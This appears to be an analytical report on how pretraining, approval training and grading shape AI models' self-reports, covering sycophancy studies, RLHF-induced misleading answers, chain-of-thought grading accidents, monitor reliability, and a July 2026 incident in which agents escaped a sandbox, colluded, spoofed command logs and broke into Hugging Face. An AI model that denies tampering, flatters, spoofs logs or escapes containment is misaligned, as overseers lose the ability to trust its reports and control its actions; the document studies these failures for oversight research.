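The argument is strongest for states like drunkenness, which would interfere with prediction, but other states may help with it. For example, the Othello network that Goldstein and Levinstein cite came to represent the board, which determines the legal moves. Confidence could be similar, because a model that can tell easy questions from hard ones will better predict where people hesitate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model's activations contain signals about how accurate and uncertain its answers are. So a model may well have a state that could cause it to say "I am sure" in roughly the right places. But pretraining rewards it for matching the writer's confidence. If it is continuing a confused student's homework,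 the best prediction may be a hesitant wrong answer to a question the model could answer correctly.

Imitation can lead a model to write falsehoods even if all of its training text is true. People who write down someone's date of birth generally know it, and a model learns to write such sentences about people whose birthdays it has no way of knowing. Kalai and colleagues compare this with an easier task, in which the model has to sort true statements from an equal number of random false ones. They prove that

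error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration and is normally small after pretraining. Birthdays have no pattern to learn, so for people missing from the training text the model sorts no better than chance, with an error rate of one half. Each person also has 364 wrong dates for every right one. The bound is then close to 1, so nearly every such birthday the model writes will be false. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be bad at predicting text.

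Developers also script what models say about feelings and consciousness. They can train a model to deny having feelings, to describe some, or to call the question open. A model that has learned such a reply thoroughly will give it regardless of what its activations contain. The reply may be true, but the overseer learns only what the developer wanted the model to say. Removing the script doesn't necessarily make the model's reports more reliable. When Ferrara used an adapter that removes a trained denial of feelings, his models still didn't reliably report the pain state he had induced.

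Habits of speech can also pass from one model to the next, because developers train new models partly on text from old ones. According to Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model learned early in its training from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

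### What approval does to a report

Approval training rewards text that raters score highly, which may not be the text a person would have written. Let s be the hidden state of a coding agent's run, either tampered or clean, and let y be its report. The agent writes y with probability π(y|s), and a rater who sees only the report gives it a score r(y). The agent's average score in state s is the sum of π(y|s)·r(y) over all possible reports, which is highest if the agent always writes the report with the highest score. Because r(y) doesn't depend on s, the same report is best in both states. A fully optimised agent therefore writes it whether or not the run was tampered with, and the report carries no information about tampering. If several reports tie for the highest score, the agent's choice among them could still depend on s, but the reward would not maintain that dependence. This resembles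 babbling in a cheap-talk game, but it can happen without anyone wanting to mislead.

Developers usually stop short of full optimisation by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, π_ref. In each state, the training then maximises

Σ π(y|s)·r(y) − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the optimum, define

π*(y|s) = π_ref(y|s)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z(s),

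where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives β·log Z(s) − β·KL(π‖π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero, its best value, when π equals π*. So the optimum is the starting model with each report's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescaled.

Suppose a denial receives a reward of 1 and an admission receives 0. Training then multiplies the odds of an admission by exp(−1/β). If an agent initially admits 60% of its tampering, the odds start at 1.5 to 1 and fall to 0.20 to 1 at β = 0.5, or to 0.027 to 1 at β = 0.25. The table assumes, as before, that the agent tampers in 10% of its runs and never confesses falsely.

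| | Share of tampering admitted | Probability of tampering after a denial | Average information per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 4.3% | 0.23 bits |
| β = 0.5 | 17% | 8.5% | 0.058 bits |
| β = 0.25 | 2.7% | 9.8% | 0.009 bits |
| No penalty | 0% | 10% | 0 bits |

In this model, approval training makes admissions rarer but no less credible. If the starting agent falsely confessed in 1% of clean runs, the probability that an admission was true would be 87% before training and 94% after it at β = 0.25, because false confessions become rarer too. An overseer of such an agent should still believe its admissions but stop relying on its denials.

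Checks change the result by making the reward depend on what happened. If a check catches a false denial with probability c and the agent then loses L, a false denial earns 1 − cL on average, so the agent gains from it only while cL is below 1. A developer who catches one false denial in 20 would need a penalty above 20 to make false denials a net loss. Smaller penalties still help. With cL = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the agent admits 17% of its tampering instead of 2.7%. Rewarding admissions would also narrow the gap in reward between denying and admitting.

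The scores of 1 and 0 are assumptions. A rater who likes candour might score admissions higher than denials, and if that rater never checked the tests, training would also encourage admissions after clean runs. The effect of approval training therefore depends on what raters prefer.

### Whether raters prefer agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should correct them. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found it in five AI assistants. They also found that people, and the preference models that developers use to imitate people's ratings, often prefer a well-written sycophantic reply. Many later papers name approval training as the cause.

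Measured rates of sycophancy depend on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which ten models changed an average of 46% of their classifications when asked only "are you sure?" In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), the user states an opinion on a philosophical question and asks the model to choose between two answers. Gemma 2 27B chose the user's answer 59.7% of the time and Qwen 3 32B did so 84% of the time. A neutral score would be about 50%. Scores also change substantially if the user phrases a view as a question instead of an assertion.

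A simple count of agreement also penalises a model for agreeing with users who are right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an automated grader that accounts for whether the user's claim deserves agreement. The paper applied it to three datasets of human choices between replies. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, people preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable reply 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three.

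Raters' preferences also varied with the subject. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. So the raters a developer chooses, and the questions it asks them, partly determine how much training rewards agreement. A weak average preference can still have a large effect, because the optimum depends on the difference in score divided by β, and training hard enough, with a small β, magnifies a small difference.

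The same researchers tested this kind of pressure with automated judges. They trained some versions of Llama 3.2 3B to satisfy rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness or social harmony, and others to satisfy rubrics that suppressed those values. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised the values. The effect was modest, especially as the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

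Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, dispute that approval training is the main source of sycophancy. They tested three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After pretraining comes instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, and then preference training, which makes preferred replies more likely than rejected ones. On a test of agreement with users' opinions, the models sided with the user this often:

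| Model | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

They also tested whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure and whether they flattered people who asked for advice. Across the three models and three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Before preference training, the instruction-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did afterward.

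That 92% understates the effect of preference training on the opinion test, where a neutral score is 50%. Tülu scored 34.8 points above neutral before preference training and 42.0 points above it afterward, so 83% of its excess agreement was already there. OLMo's largest increase came in its final stage, from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which the argument about raters doesn't explain.

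These results suggest that π_ref in the formula is already sycophantic. Approval may still be partly responsible, because AI models that had already gone through preference training wrote a sizable share of the example replies. Yang, Zehr and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. They also found that, in all three models' preference data, the preferred replies scored higher on average than the rejected ones along a direction in the model's activations associated with sycophancy. Preference training therefore seems to push models toward sycophancy, as Sharma and colleagues described, but these models had learned most of the behaviour before that stage.

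Approval may matter more in a widely used product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the update changed several things at once, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

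Information about the user also affects what a model says. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, more than twice the effect of their rubrics. An overseer who wants a frank assessment of some code may therefore do better not to reveal who wrote it or what answer they hope for.

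### Wrong answers that look right

A rater may want correct answers and still reward wrong ones that look correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects a model by having people judge its work from before and after approval training. In the reading task, the model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. The judges, 35 experienced readers, had three minutes for each reply. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could write and run their own tests. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

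For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a reward learned from people's ratings of similar arguments and another with a general reward learned from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the students, who mostly wrote a couple of simple tests.

| | Change in approval | Judges' errors, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
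|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, people judging the trained model were wrong more often than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540).

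On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the judges found the trained model's more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model was also less likely to argue for one answer and end up defending the other. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the students had to rely on tests they wrote themselves, which the programs often passed. One program that passed its judge's tests passed only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's attempt passed 58.3% of the full set, even though it failed the first test its judge wrote.

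When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This comparison is the best evidence that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem. The models had only about 7 billion parameters and are now old, and judges with more time might do better. The experiment also doesn't show that the models represented their answers as wrong. A probe that detects deliberately planted bad code almost perfectly did little better than guessing on these models' wrong programs.

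### Indifference to the truth

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard to whether it is true. It differs from lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to contradict it. The concept fits a coding agent that writes "I changed no tests" out of habit.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measure this indifference with an index,

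BI = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|.

A model's belief is the probability it gives to a statement when it answers a multiple-choice question about it, and its claim is whether it asserts the statement to a user. The index is near 0 if the model reliably asserts what it believes or reliably asserts the opposite, and near 1 if its claims are unrelated to its beliefs. It can't score the most extreme case, a model that always makes the same claim, because the correlation between beliefs and claims is then undefined.

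In their main experiment, an assistant helps a shopper who wants a product with a certain feature and can see only the prices. The assistant's private information about the cheapest product either confirms the feature, rules it out or leaves it unknown. Liang and colleagues compared models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. For Llama 3 8B, the results were:

| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training |
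|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Because the three conditions were equally common, the complete results, including statements that the feature was missing or uncertain, show how much a shopper could learn from the assistant. Its claim carried about 0.47 bits of information before training and 0.11 bits afterwards. Statements that the feature was missing fell from 27% of replies to 11%, but they were correct 79% of the time after training, compared with 75% before. This fits the prediction that approval training makes unwelcome reports rarer without making them less credible.

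After training, the models' multiple-choice answers still reflected the information they had been given, which suggests that the training hadn't confused them about the facts. But what they told shoppers depended much less on that information, and the index rose by 0.285. Over 80% of the trained model's replies received the highest satisfaction rating. Paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, also became more common, and its estimated harm to the shopper nearly doubled.

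The counts of paltering and similar habits are less reliable than the figures in the table, because human annotators agreed only slightly better than chance on what qualified. The effects were also smaller on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, where training raised the rates of four such habits by about 8 to 10%, compared with 27 to 58% in the shopping task.

Approval training had much larger effects in Liang's and Wen's experiments than in the three open models that Yang, Zehr and colleagues studied. The findings are compatible because the training differed. Liang and Wen trained models on narrow tasks in which the people giving approval couldn't see the truth or didn't have time to check it. The three open models went through general-purpose preference training, where raters could probably see much of what they were comparing in the text itself. Rating a coding agent's statement about its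 own conduct is more like the shopping task, unless the rater checks the files.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Grading against correct answers can still reward uninformative text. Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model maximises its expected score by always guessing when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that confident falsehoods survive later training because developers optimise models for these tests. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

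The reward here depends on the facts, but not on whether the model knew them. Training therefore weakens the link between the text and the model's uncertainty, so a reader can't tell a remembered date from a guess. Under the usual scoring, a model that always guesses beats an otherwise identical one that admits when it doesn't know. It would also have favoured Mythos 5.1 over its predecessor on Anthropic's closed-book quiz.

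Penalizing wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining earns zero, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. Rewarding "I don't know" has a similar effect. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards of this kind significantly reduced incorrect answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

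When the grader is a language model, a confident tone may be enough to get a wrong answer accepted. Anthropic used a set of realistic examples to test its system for detecting cheating during training, and the system caught about 90% of them. One example it didn't reliably catch was a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grading model accepted it.

### When graders see the reasoning

These incentives apply to whatever text the grader sees, so showing it the chain of thought would extend them to the model's reasoning. Penalising reasoning that reveals misconduct can remove the evidence without stopping the misconduct, although OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that light use of such a penalty can produce better-behaved agents.

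Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that they had accidentally let graders see models' reasoning. Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to reward code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes involved computer use, office tasks and some science and mathematics problems, and in some cases the reward code included preference models. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

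Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but it thinks it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test, a model has to complete a hidden side task without revealing it in long written reasoning. The success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is also more capable in general, so the rise may have nothing to do with the error.

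*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that an earlier, smaller error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples. Redwood argues that Anthropic could have caught the larger error by inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code received. That many examples would almost certainly include an affected one at a rate of 8%, but would include one only about 1% of the time at a rate of 0.01%, so preventing small exposures requires automatic checks.

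Redwood Research applauded OpenAI for apparently not letting graders see models' reasoning during training. OpenAI then built a system to detect this mistake, scanned its past training runs, and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several recent models. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI found no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores from giving them access to the reasoning, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on monitorability. It didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts.

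According to the review, this is moderately strong evidence that the accident did little harm, and it removes about 80% of the concern raised by the disclosure. But both measurements could miss a rare effect. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader had marked down only those. That would be 15 in a million attempts overall (the review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake). The model could have learned to stop mentioning the goal while its monitorability score stayed the same. The review puts the chance of such suppression at perhaps 3%, but there was so much training that even a very weak pressure could matter.

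Redwood suspects that other parts of training affect the reasoning more than these accidents did. Rewards for the final output can change how a model writes its reasoning, even if no grader sees that reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because they don't distinguish strongly between the space for reasoning and the space for the answer. If he is right, hiding the reasoning from graders protects it only partly, because a model that learns to write agreeable reports may start to write its reasoning the same way.

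## What human readers and automated monitors get from the text

A coding agent could write a complete and honest account of its work and still leave the developer with a false belief, because the developer may misunderstand or misjudge the account. An automated monitor can fail in the same way.

### A jury with the answer key

Li and colleagues tested automated readers under generous conditions. They had DeepSeek-14B, a small open reasoning model, decide whether programs contained a security vulnerability, what type it was, and whether an attacker could exploit it. Three OpenAI models then served as a jury, rating each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect by majority vote. Each juror saw the program, DeepSeek-14B's reasoning and answer, and a reference answer.

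On 59 held-out analyses, the jury matched the verdict of a person familiar with security analysis 42% of the time. Labeling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. The jury also did worse than this baseline on analyses by two larger models. The jury had enough information to do better, because a second expert who saw exactly what the jury saw agreed moderately with the first (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The jury's agreement with either expert was about 0.15.

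In one case, the model's explanation was that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. In C, a null character marks the end of a string. The function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop there, so the copy fits. The jury unanimously accepted the model's explanation, but both experts rejected it.

The jury's accuracy doesn't show how much an overseer could learn from its verdicts. Adding up the counts for all three models gives a clearer picture:

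| Jury's verdict | Person said correct | Person said partially correct | Person said incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (68 analyses) | 58 | 7 | 3 |
| Partially correct (78) | 26 | 25 | 27 |
| Incorrect (25) | 18 | 3 | 4 |

A verdict of "correct" raised the probability that the analysis was fully correct from 60% to 85%. A verdict of "incorrect" would have misled an overseer who took it literally, because 72% of those analyses were fully correct. An overseer looking for bad analyses should have rechecked the ones the jury called partially correct, which included 27 of the 34 that the person had rejected.

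Li and colleagues deliberately included many cases the monitor had got wrong, so the jury would probably do better on an ordinary sample. A stricter rubric made jurors quote code as evidence for each condition of the vulnerability, but the jury then rated almost no analysis correct. This is the elicitation error described earlier, in which a monitor misjudges the information it has. Making the model's reasoning more faithful wouldn't correct it.

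### A monitor that didn't need the reasoning

In their other case study, Li and colleagues edited multiple-choice questions to include a professor's endorsement of a wrong answer. They then asked GPT-5.4 to detect when the endorsement had changed DeepSeek-14B's answer. GPT-5.4 classified all 22 test cases correctly from the question, the reasoning, the final answer and the answer key.

The reasoning may have contributed nothing to the monitor's score of 22 out of 22. In the 11 changed cases the model had given the professor's answer, and in the 11 unchanged cases it had given the right answer, so a rule based only on the final answer would have scored the same. To show that the reasoning helped, researchers would have to show that the monitor does worse without it.

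Li and colleagues use the two studies to distinguish faithfulness and monitorability from two other properties. Reasoning visibility means only that an observer can see some form of the reasoning. Mechanistic localisability means that researchers can find a compact part of the network and predictably change the behaviour by altering it. They also count a behaviour as monitorable only for a particular kind of monitor, and only if that monitor beats a baseline.

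The professor's influence was easy to monitor, but seven attempts to find a compact mechanism for it failed. Of the selected reasoning traces, 73% mentioned the professor, which doesn't establish that they described the influence accurately. In the security study, the jury judged the analyses badly, even though some evidence suggested that the stated reasoning had internal support. When the researchers removed a direction associated with identifying a vulnerability, 15 of 59 verdicts changed, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions.

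Li and colleagues want anyone who makes a claim about oversight to list the links the claim depends on and mark each one as supported, unsupported or assumed. For example, a university auditing a tutoring assistant could use the GPT-5.4 monitor to flag swayed answers in cases like the 22 the monitor classified. But the university would have no basis for showing students the reasoning as a record of how the assistant reached its answers.

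### How sure the model is and how sure it sounds

People who lack the knowledge to check an answer often judge it by its explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works. Across the main experiments, 301 people each read a model's responses to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

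Models assigned a higher probability to a right answer of theirs than to a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations ranked the right answer higher only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained information about which answers to trust that their explanations mostly failed to convey. On the multiple-choice questions, people also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

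Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations of three lengths, each opening with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers trusted explanations more when they were worded more confidently and when they were longer. The extra length didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations, typically about 100 words, and 57% with a bare statement of about nine words.

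The wording couldn't have helped much, because the researchers had assigned it without regard to the model's confidence. When they analysed only the responses in which the wording happened to match that confidence, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So people can use an expression of doubt if it reflects the model's uncertainty. However, the researchers simulated this condition by selecting responses, and no participant saw explanations that consistently matched the model's confidence.

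Better judgements of the model didn't lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer in 82% of their responses. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Recognising a doubtful answer doesn't help people who can't find a better one, but an overseer can often run a test or ask an expert, so these results may understate the value of knowing when to doubt.

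### Whether explanations improve decisions

Suppose a model is right with probability q. If people accept a share a of its right answers and replace a share r of its wrong answers with right ones, their own accuracy is

qa + (1 − q)r.

An explanation that only makes people more trusting raises a, the rate at which they accept correct answers, and lowers r, the rate at which they reject wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time and each rate changes by 10 percentage points, people's accuracy improves by 8 points, even though they catch fewer errors. Researchers studying ordinary users might count this as a benefit, but an overseer whose job is to find errors should care more about r.

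*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. When the model gave a wrong answer with an explanation, participants answered correctly only 17.2% of the time, less often than when it gave a wrong answer without one. People who read explanations were also more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question, so an explanation can discourage questions that might have exposed the error.

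More persuasive text may not help either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations of varying persuasiveness appeared to make people rely more on a model's predictions, with no meaningful improvement in their average accuracy or calibration. People apparently became less selective about which predictions they followed, which offset the expected benefit of relying more on fairly accurate predictions. Persuasive explanations also made people take longer to decide.

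*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) is a clear exception. It tested people as they answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time.

| What people saw with the model's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
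| The model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | Higher than with the answer alone | Highest of the four | 72.5% |

Only people who read the language model's explanations did better than the model alone. The explanations improved both a and r, so they did more than raise trust.

The difference may lie in what readers can check. An LSAT question normally contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the question. Many of Steyvers's participants lacked the specialist knowledge to check the explanations they read. A developer can check a coding agent's argument for why a repair should work by reading the code, but the argument won't help establish whether the agent ran the tests. The judges in Wen's experiments, who became worse at spotting wrong answers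 after the model was trained for approval, had little time to check the claims they read.

Reading an explanation may also displace what the reader already knew. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports this effect, which would hurt an overseer whose main advantage is knowing something the model doesn't. Its participants read short first-person text that a model had written from Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw reasoning, and this text read as if the writer was "figuring things out in the moment". The result is therefore more relevant to processed summaries than to raw chains of thought.

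Asking readers whether they trust a model won't settle these questions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) warns that the trust people report in a system may differ from how much they rely on it.

### Which sentence mattered

An overseer who reads a chain of thought may also want to know which parts of it influenced the rest. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell. The researchers took DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B's reasoning on 15 grade-school math problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the meaning of the later sentence changed, the deleted one had influenced it.

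Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. Every question offered four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the marked sentence. Participants also saw the start of what the model wrote when that sentence was missing. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Technical education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no detectable difference.

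Agreement among readers was a poor guide to the correct answer. On 25 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct for only 40% of those questions. An overseer who asks several colleagues to interpret a passage could get a consistent but wrong answer.

The test is stricter than an ordinary reader's task, though. In one example, the problem says that James runs 60 metres in each sprint, and the model later writes, "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting the sentence that restates the problem, where most people would look for the source of that figure, made no difference, presumably because the figure was still in the original question. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did change what the model wrote next.

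A reader who chose the restatement could still have understood the arithmetic. The experiment shows that people can't reliably tell which single sentence the next one depended on, but it is weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model solved the problem. People were right 37.8% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing.

### Reconstructing motives after the Hugging Face incident

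Text was much more useful in a real investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test communicated without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research tried to find out why. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other.

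The agents' reasoning explained behaviour that would otherwise have been puzzling. The test required them to submit a secret string as proof of success, and they had worked out how to generate these strings. As METR understands it, they could have passed by submitting them. But they had read a paper about the test and mistakenly believed that a scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any string they had obtained the wrong way. Much of what they did was an attempt to get around this imagined check. It would have been difficult to discover this false belief from a log of their commands alone.

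METR had AI agents classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The analysis, which allowed several motives per agent, found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 21 wanted to help other agents. It identified understanding or accessing the scorer as the main motive for about 60%.

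The text also showed that agents often knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR scanned a sample for agents that had concluded the attack was an intended part of their task and found none. This is evidence against the explanation that the agents had misunderstood what they were allowed to do.

The agents' actions sometimes matched their stated reasons. Some agents wrote about helping the group and then ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing. Another had set up such an experiment, but reasoned that the risk outweighed the benefit and deleted it minutes before submitting its work. These matches make it more likely that the written reasons influenced the actions, but they don't prove it.

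The circumstances probably favoured informative text. The messages went to other agents with largely the same goal, so the senders had reason to be clear, like the players in Lewis's signalling game. The work also lasted for days and required agents to keep track of complicated plans. Although many agents wanted to deceive the scorer about their actions, they didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that OpenAI's efforts to avoid training on chains of thought may have contributed. Recent OpenAI models tend to write down less of their reasoning, so investigators may learn less from it.

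Some of the action logs, which are normally the standard for checking what a model says, were false. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had made the log show one command while the system ran another. One log showed a command that should have printed "REAL" but returned "SPOOFTEST". The agent noted in its reasoning that the trick had worked, which helped to explain the false log. METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind and couldn't rule out more skilful ones.

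The agents' motives are less certain than they look from the counts. METR had no time to check the classifications carefully, and it considered the two leading motives hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. METR couldn't query the main model, so it couldn't test whether an agent without the false belief about the scorer would have behaved differently. OpenAI limited the public report to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so outside readers have to rely on paraphrases for much of the evidence.

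### What automated monitors change

METR's investigators couldn't have read all this material themselves, because many transcripts contained millions of tokens. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Automated readers can also apply one set of instructions to every transcript, but the security jury showed that a monitor can apply a mistaken standard throughout.

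METR's analysis agents made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. For example, one of the studied agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked another analysis agent to review the case, and that agent suggested the first had perhaps been too critical, because other agents had approved the change.

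GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. METR didn't catch the model lying in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. The analysis could also contain errors without the model intending to lie. Two copies of a model can find the same bad argument convincing because they learned the same things.

Shared errors reduce the value of adding more monitors. Suppose one run in 10,000 involves serious misconduct, and a monitor flags 90% of the runs with misconduct and 1% of the others. The probability of misconduct after a flag is only about 0.9%. If a second monitor with the same error rates also flags the run, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, the probability rises to about 45%. If the second monitor makes exactly the same errors as the first, the probability stays at about 0.9%.

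Li and colleagues' security study gives a little evidence that using jury models from different companies helps. They replaced the OpenAI jury with one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and scored only whether the jury could tell fully correct analyses from the rest. The mixed jury got three more of the 59 cases right for DeepSeek-14B and four more of the 54 for QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. These gains are small, and the Google model returned usable votes on only about a quarter to a third of the cases. The mixed jury still didn't beat the baseline on the exact three-way verdict.

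OpenAI has since added monitoring layers that examine different material. According to Business Today, probes look for patterns in a model's activations, reviewer models read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents examine the full transcript before deciding whether to involve a person. Probes and monitors that read text probably share fewer errors than several monitors reading the same text, but the reviewer models and investigative agents could still accept the same false account.

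OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July Hugging Face incident through this system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, the system flagged a different agent's escape to the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September case is the better test because OpenAI already knew about the July incident when it built the safeguards. Neither result shows how much the system relied on the agents' reasoning rather than their actions or activations.

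## Training models to report honestly

A monitor can't recover information that a model left out of its text. Developers can instead try to change what the model writes by rewarding accurate reports more than pleasing ones during training. This requires a way to score accuracy, and the methods differ mainly in where the score comes from.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that, when prompted by a system message, follows its answer with a report called a confession. In the confession, the model lists every instruction its answer should have followed, including implicit ones, judges whether the answer followed each, and notes any uncertainties or close calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, meaning how complete and accurate it is. That score never affects the reward for the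 answer.

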